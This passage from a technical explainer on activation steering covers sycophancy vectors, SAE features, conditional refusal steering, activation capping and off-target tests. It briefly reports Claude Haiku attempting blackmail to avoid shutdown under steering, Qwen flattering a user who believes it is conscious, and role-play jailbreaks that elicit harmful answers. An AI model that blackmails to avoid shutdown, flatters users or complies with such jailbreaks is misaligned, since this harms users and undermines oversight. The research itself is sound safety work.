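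*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026), a follow-up, shows how easily this kind of extraction can fail. The researchers repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B. For each concept, they took 400 general statements, such as "Life is what you make of it", and asked the model for its thoughts on them. Half the prompts began with an instruction that activated the concept, for example to personify someone who is afraid of marriage. Every prompt ended with the same four tokens introducing the assistant's answer: a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a new line. The researchers used the same data and RFM throughout and changed only the token whose activation they recorded.

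| Concepts steered successfully, by token | Fears | Topophiles | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 74.5% | 76.7% | 46.4% | 36.3% | 72.5% | 61.3% |
| "assistant" | 9.3% | 6.7% | 24.7% | 13.5% | 78.8% | 26.6% |
| Closing marker | 10.3% | 20.0% | 62.5% | 54.7% | 99.0% | 49.3% |
| New line | 12.1% | 23.3% | 33.4% | 33.9% | 96.9% | 39.9% |
| Token chosen for each layer | 72.7% | 77.9% | 62.7% | 78.6% | 99.0% | 78.2% |

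The original study had used the closing marker, which made nine out of ten fears look impossible to steer. Moving two tokens back made three quarters of them steerable, but it made steering worse for moods. Steering may therefore fail because of a poorly chosen token, even when the model represents the concept along a usable direction.

The last row comes from a rule based on attention, the mechanism by which a transformer passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. At each layer, Davarmanesh and colleagues picked the token that drew most heavily on the added instruction. An instruction to act like someone who is afraid of snakes matters a great deal for a question about the model's greatest fear but hardly at all for one about the colour of the sky, yet ordinary labelling gives both prompts a 1. The researchers replaced the 1 with a measure of the chosen token's attention to the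 instruction, which raised the success rate above 90%. The complete method reached about 95%.

These percentages are the share of concepts that the researchers managed to add to an answer. The company wants to remove flattery, and a slight fall in flattery is harder to recognise in an answer than an added fear of marriage.

### Choosing a feature from a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder requires no contrasting examples, but someone must train it or find a published one for the right model and layer. The remaining work is finding the relevant feature. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token of Claude 3 Sonnet, so a conversation of 1,000 tokens could involve up to 300,000 feature activations. Researchers usually narrow the search by reading the texts that activate a feature most strongly, or by asking a language model to describe them.

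Those texts show when a feature is active, but not what happens when someone changes it, which depends on how later layers use it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026 gives an example with features from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce the MLPs' computations. When asked for the colour of grass in one word, the model activated two features that seemed to be about green. Similar texts activated them, and both directly promoted words for green. Inhibiting one changed the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other did nothing.

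The two features connected to different later features. The ineffective one fed into features for the six-character codes that specify colours in software, so it controlled a colour's code but not its ordinary name. When the researchers asked for the code for green, inhibiting that feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

Anthropic then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, in which only one feature per group affected the answer to a given prompt, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing would average 0.5, the effective feature scored 0.457 when Opus had only the activating texts, which is hardly better than guessing. Adding the tokens that each feature promoted improved the score only slightly, to 0.446. The activating texts and the connected later features together gave 0.381, and all three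 kinds of information gave 0.355. Ten groups is a small sample, and Anthropic describes the work as preliminary.

The same problem came up when the researchers tested several features for desperation in a scenario where an AI assistant about to be shut down can blackmail the person responsible. Only one feature made Claude Haiku 4.5 attempt blackmail when strengthened. The others were connected to features for discussing desperation. Similarly, an SAE could have one feature for text about flatterers and another that makes the model flatter, and both might be labelled "sycophancy".

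The company should therefore use the activating texts to draw up a shortlist and use steering to choose from it. OpenAI found the toxic-persona feature in much the same way. Steering tests take more computation than reading labels. Testing fifty candidates at four strengths on 200 prompts requires 40,000 answers, and a person or a model has to grade them.

### Vectors built for a chosen effect

Even the right feature can make a poor steering vector. An SAE learns its direction dᵢ in order to rebuild activations, and adding that direction may also change many other features. SAE-targeted steering measures those changes before choosing a vector. Researchers try many steering vectors, observe how the features respond, and fit a linear function

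ŷ = sT + c

where s is the steering vector, ŷ is the list of predicted changes in all the features, and T and c are the fitted numbers. They then look for an s that is predicted to raise the target feature and do little else.

Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, combined this with contrasting examples. Their method, feature-guided activation additions (FGAA), passes both sets of examples through an SAE and subtracts the average feature strengths. The result is a list of features that differ between the sets, which people can inspect. The researchers drop features that are active more than 1% of the time, since these say little about any one trait, along with features that respond mainly to the token that begins every text. They keep the strongest of the remaining features as a target t and compute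 the vector

s = Tt / ‖Tt‖ − Tc / ‖Tc‖

Roughly speaking, the first term aims at the target, and the second corrects for changes that the fitted function predicts whatever the steering vector.

The team compared four kinds of vector in two Gemma models on nine goals, of which praise is the closest to sycophancy. GPT-4o-mini graded each completion from 0 to 1 for showing the intended behaviour and for coherence, and the final score is the product of the two grades.

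| Vector | 2B, praise | 2B, all nine goals | 9B, praise | 9B, all nine goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means (CAA) | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Single SAE feature | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| SAE-targeted | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Feature-guided (FGAA) | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.40 |

For praise, a single SAE feature beat the difference of means in both models, but it came last over all nine goals. SAEs also lost to simple baselines in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025). FGAA had the best average in both models, but its lead was smaller in the larger model, where the difference of means won on three of the nine goals. The researchers also tuned the number of features FGAA kept, which may have helped it. Each completion was only 33 tokens long and began with "I think", so the scores are weak evidence of how the methods would work in a long conversation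 with a user who wants approval.

FGAA needs contrasting examples, an SAE and the fitted function, which takes a long time to produce for each layer. When Soo and colleagues ran their tests, fitted functions were publicly available only for layer 12 of the two Gemma models. A developer working with another model would have to make one.

### Vectors trained on comparisons

If the company has already collected comparisons for DPO, it can train a steering vector on them and leave the model's weights alone. Bi-directional preference optimization (BiPO) does so with a loss very close to DPO's:

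L = −E[ log σ( dβ log( π(y_w|h + dv) / π(y_w|h) ) − dβ log( π(y_l|h + dv) / π(y_l|h) ) ) ]

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer, and the unsteered model takes the place of π_ref. The number d is chosen at random to be +1 or −1. Training adjusts v so that adding it (d = +1) favours the preferred answer and subtracting it (d = −1) favours the rejected one. In Gemma-2-2B the vector has 2,304 numbers, compared with more than 2 billion in the weights. A related method, RePS, also trains in both directions but drops the comparison with a reference model.

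*YaPO* (Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues, 2026) trains the vector as a list of changes to SAE features. It resembles FSRL, except that YaPO learns one fixed list, while FSRL's adapter computes new changes for every token. The researchers tested YaPO on questions about everyday customs in countries that share a language, such as Brazil, Portugal and Mozambique. YaPO's loss fell below 0.1 within 150 training steps, while BiPO's was still above 0.3 after 600.

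The gap in loss did not appear in every comparison of results. On the Portuguese-language questions that named the country, the unsteered Gemma-2-2B averaged 26.2%. YaPO raised this to 44.0% and BiPO to 31.2%, but a difference of means, which needs no training, reached 42.8%. A vector trained on the company's comparisons could also lower its loss mainly through style, as FSRL's adapter did.

### Neurons as ready-made vectors

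Each neuron in an MLP already has an output vector (the value vector of the previous section), which it adds to the residual stream when it fires. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 of these vectors, and using them requires neither an SAE nor contrasting examples. The difficulty is deciding which neurons to change.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* selects neurons with gradients, which estimate how much the output would change if a neuron fired more or less strongly. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verb agree with the subject. When a model was asked for the capital of the state containing a given city, small groups of neurons handled particular steps, such as going from the city to its state, and steering them changed the answer. Neurons also described the model's computations as sparsely as SAE features did, which weakens a main reason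 for training an SAE.

Many recent models, including Llama, use gated MLPs, in which the strength of neuron i is

mᵢ(h) = g(aᵢ · h) (kᵢ · h)

with two input vectors, aᵢ and kᵢ, instead of one. The second factor can be negative, so the same neuron may push along its output vector in one text and against it in another. Before strengthening a neuron, a developer has to check which way it pushes on the prompts in question.

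If the company kept the model from before preference training, it can shortlist neurons by comparing them across the two versions, as Shone and Dunlap did. Grammar and geography are easier cases than flattery, though, because a few neurons can determine whether the model writes "is" or "are". If sycophancy is spread as thinly over the network as most of DPO's effect on toxic language was, changing a few neurons will leave most of it in place.

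### Separating examples is not enough

Candidate vectors can be compared quickly by how well they separate flattering from frank answers, but good separation means very little on the examples used to build the vector. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers. With 400 prompts, some direction in that space will almost always separate the two sets perfectly, even if the prompts were assigned to the sets at random.

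Separation on new examples is better evidence that the vector tracks a real difference, but the later layers may still make no use of that difference. Let w be the gradient of the log-odds of a flattering answer with respect to the activation. For a small steering strength,

change in log-odds ≈ α (w · v̂)

In the toy example, v̂ is about (0.89, 0, −0.45). If the later layers use only the first number, w is (1, 0, 0), and subtracting one unit of v̂ lowers the log-odds by 0.89, which turns even odds of flattery into about 0.41 to 1. If they use only the second number, w is (0, 1, 0), and the same step has no effect. The vector separates the examples equally well in both cases, because separation depends only on the activations, not on w.

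Davarmanesh and colleagues found a related pattern when choosing tokens. Picking the token whose activations differed most between prompts with and without the added instruction improved steering less than the attention rule did. They suspect that some of the difference in activations was unrelated to the concept. For example, an added instruction moves every later word to a new position in the prompt, and position alone changes the activations. The experiment only partly supports the argument, because it measured the size of the gap between the two sets of prompts, not how accurately a classifier could tell them apart. The two green features are more direct evidence, since both were active on the question about grass but only one affected the answer.

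### Checks before use

The company should test its vector on prompts that weren't used to build it, preferably on different subjects. If the examples concerned business plans and poems, the test could use medical questions and arithmetic. A team that compares 50 candidate vectors on the same test prompts will pick one that scored well partly by chance, so it needs a new set of prompts to measure how well that vector works.

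A second risk is that flattery falls because steering with v has damaged the model's writing. Random vectors of the same length as v help to detect this. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any given one is typically around 1/64, so a random vector should have almost no specific effect on sycophancy. If v cuts flattering answers by 30% and random vectors cut them by 25%, most of the reduction comes from the general disturbance to the model. A couple of dozen random vectors give a more reliable comparison than one, since their effects vary.

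The company should also steer in both directions. Adding v should produce more flattery, and subtracting it should produce less. A feature that can add a trait may not be able to remove it. An SAE feature can't have a negative strength, so if it is already at zero on the prompts where the assistant flatters people, the flattery must come from something else and clamping the feature to zero won't change it.

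Finally, the vector may represent the wording of the examples. Bounhar and colleagues wrote each of their questions in two forms, one that named the user's country and one that left the model to infer it from dialect and circumstances. The company could do the same with one user who says she is proud of her plan and another whose hopes show only in how she describes it. A harder test is to change the language. The concept vectors in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* transferred from one human language to another. The company's most important test prompts are those in which the user is right. If subtracting v makes the assistant contradict those users too, v represents agreement in general, and the company has to rebalance its examples.

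## Choosing how strongly, where and when to intervene

If the company's sycophancy vector passes those checks, the company still has to decide how to change the activation and by how much, at which layers and tokens, and whether to do so on every prompt. Depending on these settings, the same vector can make the assistant more frank or turn its answers into gibberish.

### Operations on an activation

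Let v be a unit vector for the trait, and let the dot product s = ⟨h, v⟩ be the projection of the activation h onto v. Every operation in the table changes only the component of h along v. The last two columns show the results when s starts at 2 and at 7.

| Operation | Formula | 2 becomes | 7 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a vector (α = −3) | h′ = h + αv | −1 | 4 |
| Set a fixed value (c = 5) | h′ = h + (c − s)v | 5 | 5 |
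| Remove the direction | h′ = h − sv | 0 | 0 |
| Rescale (k = 0.5) | h′ = h + (k − 1)sv | 1 | 3.5 |
| Impose a floor (τ = 5) | h′ = h − v·min(s − τ, 0) | 5 | 7 |
| Impose a ceiling (τ = 5) | h′ = h − v·max(s − τ, 0) | 2 | 5 |

Adding a steering vector shifts every activation by the same amount, even where the trait is absent. This suits a change the developer wants everywhere, such as a more formal tone. Clamping, the method used for Golden Gate Claude, sets a feature to a fixed value. It removes differences in the feature's strength between tokens, which suited a demonstration meant to bring up the bridge whatever the text.

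Removing a direction sets the projection onto it to zero, which is not always a neutral value. In the previous section's toy example, frank answers had an average projection of −0.45 and flattering ones 1.79, so zero is close to the frank average. If the averages had been 20 and 22, zero would be a value the model never produces, and removing the direction would disturb the model far more than subtracting 2 from the projection.

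Rescaling changes an activation in proportion to its current value. Halving an SAE feature does nothing where the feature is inactive, so it can weaken a trait but cannot introduce one. A vector made by contrasting examples is less convenient to rescale because projections onto it can be negative. If a frank answer has a projection of −0.45, halving the projection to −0.225 makes the answer slightly less frank.

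A floor or ceiling changes only activations beyond the limit. With a floor of τ = 5 and a projection of 2, min(2 − 5, 0) is −3, and subtracting −3v raises the projection to 5. With a projection of 7, min(7 − 5, 0) is 0 and nothing changes. To reduce flattery, the company would want a ceiling. In the toy example, a ceiling at the midpoint of 0.67 lowers the average flattering answer from 1.79 to 0.67 and leaves the average frank answer unchanged.

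### Why the effect rises and then falls

At small strengths, doubling α roughly doubles the change in the log-odds of flattery. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyses a simplified theoretical model and finds that, when α is close to 0, steering increases cross-entropy, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, in proportion to α². Doubling a small α therefore quadruples this increase, but the increase starts out so small that gentle steering does little damage.

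Neither approximation holds at high strengths. Most transformers rescale an activation to a standard length before each layer uses it, so its direction matters more than its size. If an activation has length 15 and is at right angles to v, the cosine between the original and steered activations is 0.89 at α = 7.5, 0.71 at α = 15 and 0.24 at α = 60. At α = 60, the later layers receive mostly v and little of the user's question, which is unlike the inputs they were trained on. The text becomes repetitive or incoherent, and once it is incoherent it no longer expresses the trait.

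Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, measured this curve for 50 behaviours. These included personality traits, misaligned behaviours such as sycophancy and deception, recognisable types such as pirates and vegan advocates, formatting habits, and public figures such as Marie Curie. For each behaviour, they built a difference-of-means vector at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B. They used five prompts that elicited the behaviour and five that elicited the opposite or something neutral, and combined each prompt with 20 questions. They then tried steering strengths from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait, coherence and relevance to the question.

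Trait scores rose with steering strength up to a low to moderate level, then fell. Coherence and relevance fell from the start and approached zero at the highest strengths. A few behaviours, mostly formatting habits, benefited from stronger steering.

Average trait scores under steering were 90.8 for personality traits, 71.3 for misaligned behaviours, 67.1 for recognisable types and 51.4 for public figures. Prompting alone brought the same model to 89.1 on public figures, so the model had the relevant facts but the vector failed to bring them out. Bas and Novak conclude that steering adjusts dispositions well but does not supply knowledge. Their strength sweep supports this only in part. Public figures again did worst, but recognisable types and formatting habits reached the highest peaks, while personality traits and misaligned behaviours peaked lower and declined sooner.

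Bas and Novak also found that the gap between the positive and negative examples did not predict how well a vector steered (the correlation was −0.045), so the company can't determine the right strength from the vector itself. For the vegan persona, which they use as an illustration, vectors built from more examples could be applied at higher strengths before quality collapsed.

Sycophancy was among the behaviours that steering increased most easily compared with prompting. But the sweep used only positive strengths, which add a trait, and the company wants to remove one. Answers also averaged only 49.3 for coherence and 44.0 for relevance, so a high trait score often came with a poor answer.

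Steering can also damage answers by making them too long. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one of three methods for steering a model towards compassion lengthened its answers from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 once the strength reached 4. The other two didn't make answers longer than the baseline. A grader who looks only for compassion could miss this, so the company should record answer length during its own sweep.

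### An Eiffel Tower version of Golden Gate Claude

The useful range of steering strengths can be narrow. In an attempt to recreate the bridge demonstration in an open model, no single strength suited two different prompts. The attempt used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and an SAE feature for the Eiffel Tower at layer 15 of 32. When asked "Who are you?", the model described itself as a large metal structure at a strength of 8 and produced repetitive gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and clearly mentioned the tower at 11.

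Another language model graded answers to 50 prompts across a sweep of steering strengths, giving each answer 0 to 2 for mentioning the tower, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score, used to find the best compromise, was the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is zero if any of them is zero. It peaked when the strength was about half the typical length of an activation at that layer, or roughly twice 4.77, the highest strength the feature had reached in ordinary text. At higher strengths, mentions of the tower became rarer again and the model produced strings such as "E E E E".

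Even the best setting was a poor compromise. On 400 prompts, its average grades were 1.03 for mentioning the tower, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. Holding the feature at a fixed strength instead of adding a constant produced more mentions without hurting fluency, although AxBench had found addition more effective in Gemma models. Making sampling less random and penalizing repeated words improved fluency. Steering eight Eiffel Tower features across four layers improved results only marginally.

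A strength that works in one model can fail in another. Golden Gate Claude ran at ten times its feature's maximum observed activation, whereas Llama almost always produced gibberish above about four times the maximum. The figure of half the typical activation length comes from one feature in one model, so it is only a starting point for a sweep. Other scales don't transfer between models any better, including the range of −5 to 5 that Anthropic found usable in Claude 3 Sonnet.

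### Layers and tokens

Features in early layers tend to respond to particular words, and features in late layers tend to promote particular next words, so developers who want to change something more abstract, such as flattery, usually start with the middle layers. A strength that works at one layer may not work at another, because activations grow from layer to layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an activation's typical length is close to its layer number, so a strength of 7.5 is half the typical length at layer 15 but only a quarter at layer 30. Expressing strength as a fraction of the typical length makes layers easier to compare. Bas and Novak steered only at layer 15, and they acknowledge that some of the less steerable behaviours might have been easier to steer at other layers.

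The effects of steering depend on which tokens the developer steers. Steering the prompt continues to influence the answer even if it stops when the answer begins, because the model attends to the prompt as it writes. It may also alter how the model represents what the user wrote, including the facts in a business plan. Steering only the answer leaves that representation unchanged, but the developer must still steer the last token of the prompt, because the model computes the first word of the answer from that position.

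Refusals depend heavily on the first few tokens of an answer, so a short intervention may be enough to change them. Flattery can appear in any paragraph, so the company could start by steering the whole answer but not the prompt, particularly if its vector came from activations recorded during answers, as persona vectors do. It can then check whether steering the prompt as well removes more flattery or makes the assistant misread its users.

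### Acting only when a condition holds

The limits in the table depend on the trait's own direction. A developer may instead want the intervention to depend on something else, such as the subject of the prompt. Conditional activation steering, which Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, uses one vector to decide whether to act and another to change the behaviour:

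h′ = h + f·αv, where f = 1 if sim(h, proj_c h) > θ, and f = 0 otherwise

Here c is the condition vector and proj_c h is the part of h that lies along c. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between h and that part, which equals |⟨h, c⟩| / (‖h‖ ‖c‖). It is 0 when h is at right angles to c and 1 when they lie along the same line. In practice the researchers also apply a squashing function to the projection. A search over the training examples picks the threshold θ, the layer to check, and whether the condition holds above or below the threshold. Once the condition holds, the model adds the behaviour vector at every later step.

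The researchers built c by contrasting activations from the whole of 4,050 harmful prompts with those from harmless ones. They built the refusal vector v from the openings of answers that refused or complied. They tested the combination on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones. The table gives the refusal rates for three of the models.

| Model | Harmful, unsteered | Harmful, steered | Harmless, unsteered | Harmless, steered |
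|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

Adding the refusal vector without a condition also made the models refuse far more harmless prompts, including a request to name two countries that use the euro. Conditions can be combined, for example so that a model refuses prompts about either hate speech or legal advice. Reversing the comparison makes a model refuse prompts on every subject except one, such as health. Rules that suppressed refusals sometimes interfered with rules that added them.

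Restricting a model to one subject worked best when that subject differed clearly from the others; for example, it worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions. This is a problem for the company because approval-seeking is not a subject. Two people can submit the same business plan, one hoping for praise and the other for criticism. To build the condition vector, the company would need pairs of prompts that differ only in what the user hopes to hear. Steering also helps less if the condition misses some approval-seeking prompts. If it catches 80% of them, and steering halves the flattery on those, total flattery on approval-seeking prompts falls by only 40%.

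### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied a floor to a much broader disposition, a model's tendency to behave as the helpful assistant its developers trained it to be. They studied three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With help from Claude, they listed 275 roles, from editor and consultant to ghost and leviathan. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under five instructions, which gave 1,200 answers. Another model judged whether each answer played the role fully, partly or not at all.

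The average activation over the tokens of suitable answers gave a vector for each role. The researchers also collected 1,200 answers from each model behaving normally, and computed

v = (average for the normal Assistant) − (average of the fully played roles)

They did this at every layer. The resulting direction was similar to the main direction along which the roles varied, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. The evaluator and consultant roles lay towards the Assistant end, and the ghost and bard roles lay towards the other. When the researchers added the direction to base models, which have no assistant training, the models described themselves more often as therapists or consultants and less often in religious terms. So assistant training seems to build on characters the model has already learned, much as bad fine-tuning data strengthened an existing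 persona feature in GPT-4o.

Pushing the instruction-trained models away from the Assistant end made them more likely to take on a role completely, and Qwen invented a birthplace and years of work experience. Stronger pushes often produced mystical, theatrical prose, so strength affected the kind of change as well as its size.

To see whether models leave the Assistant persona without being pushed, Lu and colleagues had three other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four kinds of subject. The models stayed close to the Assistant end when coding and mostly did when helping with writing, although Gemma drifted somewhat there. All three moved well away from that end in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. Llama moved furthest in the philosophical ones.

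Where a model's answer fell on the axis depended mostly on the latest user message, rather than on the gradual slide that the word "drift" suggests. The message's content accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the answer's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept models near the Assistant end or brought them back to it. Emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own nature moved them away.

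In a test that varied the role in the first turn, distance from the Assistant end correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with harmful answers to later requests. Angels and demons lay at similar distances, but the demon role led to more harmful answers. The axis is therefore more useful for detecting that a model has left its usual persona than for identifying the persona it has adopted.

Always adding the Assistant direction would reduce harmful answers, but Anthropic says it could also harm the model's abilities. The researchers therefore used the floor from the table above, which they call activation capping. They set τ at the 25th percentile of the projections in their role-playing data, which they say is close to the average for normal Assistant answers. If so, a large share of normal answers falls below the floor, and capping changes those as well as rare departures. Capping helped only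 when it covered several neighbouring layers, probably because layers after a single cap can move the activation back below the floor.

The main test used 1,100 jailbreak attempts covering 44 categories of harm. Each attempt told the model to play a character likely to comply and then asked a harmful question. The researchers tested capping on Qwen and Llama but not on Gemma.

| Model | Layers capped | Harmful answers, uncapped | Harmful answers, capped | One ability score, uncapped and capped |
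|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 46–53 of 64 | 83% | 41% | School mathematics (GSM8K): 81% and 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56–71 of 80 | 65% | 33% | Emotional intelligence (EQ-Bench): 83.1% and 84.1% |

Both capped models kept roughly their original scores for following instructions and general knowledge. They still answered between a third and two fifths of the jailbreaks harmfully, about half the rate without capping. Anthropic's summary also reports a reduction of about half, but the paper puts it at nearly 60%. The result may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the layers and threshold by comparing scores on these same kinds of test.

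They then replayed several long conversations with the same user messages. In one, a user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. The uncapped model told the user that they were "touching the edges of something real", while the capped model responded more cautiously and encouraged healthier behaviour. In another, Llama without capping missed that a user was in a mental health crisis. With capping, it identified the distress and suggested that the user contact other people.

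Lu and colleagues describe Qwen's uncapped replies about consciousness as sycophantic, so capping may help the company with long, emotional conversations. It is less likely to help with an ordinary request for comments on a business plan, where an assistant can flatter the user without leaving its usual persona. To limit that flattery, the company would need a ceiling on the sycophancy vector itself.

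### The smallest change that is enough

A floor moves an activation only as far as needed to bring its projection up to τ, so it already adapts its strength to each input. But two moves of equal length can have very different effects on the next token, so a method that minimises disturbance should measure those effects directly.

Minimally Invasive Steering Vector Optimization (MISVO), by Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, does this for each prompt separately. It adds a vector uₜ to the activation just before the model converts it into token probabilities, with a different vector at each position t of the answer. It chooses the vectors to

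maximise E[ R(x, y) ] − λ · ½ Σₜ uₜᵀ Fₜ uₜ

R(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, and λ sets the strength of the penalty for changing the model's probabilities. The Fisher information matrix Fₜ gives an estimate of how much the steering vector uₜ changes them. If W is the matrix that turns an activation into token scores, then Wuₜ lists the changes in those scores, and uₜᵀFₜuₜ is their variance under the model's original probabilities. For small changes, half this variance approximates the KL divergence from the unsteered model, the same quantity that RLHF penalises.

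Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens, and steering raises one token's score by 1 and lowers the other's by 1. If both tokens were equally likely before steering, the variance is 1 and the penalty, before multiplying by λ, is 0.5. If the model already gave one token a 99% probability, the variance is about 0.04 and the penalty about 0.02. Raising both scores by 1 adds no penalty, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. A penalty on the length of uₜ would not reflect these differences.

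MISVO starts with no steering and samples a batch of answers. It moves the steering vectors towards the answers that earned more reward and away from changes that incur a penalty, then repeats and returns the best answer found. On 100 prompts from a human-preference dataset, with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, it reached an average reward of 9.60 with a measured KL divergence of 47.5, summed over the answer. Without the penalty, the reward was 9.31 and the divergence 162.2. A penalty on vector length held the divergence to 0.92 but reduced the reward to 8.39, less than the 8.89 from picking the best of 256 unsteered answers.

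Across four models and two kinds of task, MISVO had the highest average reward in six of seven comparisons, including a tie with best-of-many sampling. But on the preference prompts, the same reward model guided the search and scored the answers, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better answer. The method also takes a lot of computation because it generates 256 answers per prompt for the smaller models and 1,024 for the larger ones.

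MISVO fits its vectors to a reward instead of looking for a direction that represents flattery. Unlike labelled features, the vectors have no descriptions to look up. To use MISVO against sycophancy, the company would need a reward that reliably penalizes flattery, so it would still depend on good comparisons or a trustworthy grader.

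## Testing for unwanted side effects

Suppose the company caps its sycophancy vector, and flattery falls by half on new prompts. The assistant may also start to contradict users who are right, answer dangerous requests or make mistakes in arithmetic. Researchers call these unintended changes off-target effects. The company has to test for them because a vector overlaps with many other directions, and nobody can work out from its numbers what the later layers will do with it.

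| What to test | For the sycophancy vector | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Target behaviour | Praising weak work, dropping a correct answer | How often the answer changes when only the user's hopes change |
| Closely related behaviour | Agreeing with users who are right, comforting people who need it | Agreement with true claims, a grader's score for warmth |
| General ability | Knowledge, mathematics, following instructions | MMLU, GSM8K |
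| Fluency | Repetition, broken sentences, padding | A grader's score, answer length |
| Other safety properties | Refusing harmful requests, avoiding stereotypes, telling the truth | Refusal rates, a bias test, TruthfulQA |

The company should then repeat every row with changed prompts, such as prompts in other languages, longer conversations, conversations in which the user keeps pushing back, and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). It should run each prompt both with steering on and with steering off.

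It helps to decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable on each test. With 500 prompts, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so a small loss can go unnoticed. If none of 500 harmful prompts gets a harmful answer, the true rate could still be about 0.6%. A team that runs 20 tests at the usual 5% significance level should expect one to show a change by chance.

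### Twenty-nine features of Claude 3 Sonnet

In October 2024, Anthropic published an early test of this kind. Its researchers chose 29 features, most related to social bias or politics, from the largest SAE they had trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. They steered with one feature at a time, at nine strengths from −20 to 20, and ran every test on every feature. They measured ability with MMLU and PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. They measured nine kinds of social bias with BBQ, a multiple-choice test of whether the model relies on stereotypes, and used other multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration.

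For all 29 features, MMLU accuracy stayed fairly stable at strengths between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. PubMedQA results were similar. Steering within that range can still change the model's answers. *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024) gives the model's completions of a sentence about asking a nurse a question. Without steering, some completions used "he" and others used "she". With the "Gender bias awareness" feature at 5, the model gave one completion, with "she", and added a comment on the history of nursing. At 12, it wrote about women in elementary teaching.

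Raising that feature from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10%, although a reader might expect a decrease from its label. The same change increased the age bias score by 13%, an off-target effect larger than the effect on gender bias.

The political questions gave a similar result. Raising an anti-abortion feature across the same range increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, and raising a feature for left-wing politics reduced them by 47%, as expected. (These seem to be percentage points, since Anthropic describes a fall from 25% to nearly zero as a decrease of 25%.) But the anti-abortion feature also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the immigration feature increased them by only 3.9%. According to its description, the immigration feature responds to the narrower idea of foreigners taking jobs from native workers, which may partly explain its small effect.

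The link between views on abortion and immigration probably does not come from steering alone, because prompts produced it too. The model chose anti-immigration answers 16.3% of the time when a prompt told it that it generally supported abortion rights, and 51.5% of the time when the prompt said it generally opposed abortion. The model may have learned from its training text that certain opinions tend to go together. But a prompt for strong support of abortion rights gave 40.9%, so the pattern does not follow a simple left-to-right scale.

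Some off-target effects were beneficial. Raising the "Multiple perspectives and balance" feature from 0 to 5 lowered the overall BBQ bias score by about 3%, age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, without reducing accuracy on BBQ. A feature for neutrality and impartiality also lowered bias but may have slightly reduced accuracy. With 29 features and 11 kinds of bias, there were 319 combinations, so the largest single effects are probably partly due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the effects of these two features, because both tended to lower bias in all nine BBQ categories.

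### Why a label does not predict the effect

The texts that activate a feature do not reveal what steering with it will do, as the two features for green showed. The SAE's encoder determines which texts activate the feature, but steering uses the feature's direction in the decoder. The encoder and decoder are trained together to reconstruct activations, which does not require a feature that is active on a subject to change the model's answers about that subject in any particular way.

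A feature's label also tends to identify a subject but not a stance on it. A text about gender bias may condemn it, deny it or display it. Anthropic suggests that the "Gender bias awareness" feature made the model's answers focus on gender, and that more of them then counted as biased on BBQ.

Labels and effects also fail to match when researchers start from the effect. Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* split steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B into SAE features. The feature for the intended concept was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, not significantly better than chance. Inaccurate labels could account for some of these failures, but the company still can't assume that a vector that reduces flattery contains the feature labelled "sycophancy", or that it contains little else.

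Anthropic's study has several limits. Multiple-choice questions test only a small part of what an assistant does, and the researchers suggested having people compare open-ended answers instead. They estimated probabilities from ten answers per question, so the standard error for a single question can be as high as 16 percentage points, although averaging over many questions reduces it. They used one SAE, and they applied steering to the user's question as well as the model's answer. The list of features included three for agreement or empathy, but none of the tests measured flattery.

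### Refusal steering in Phi-3 Mini

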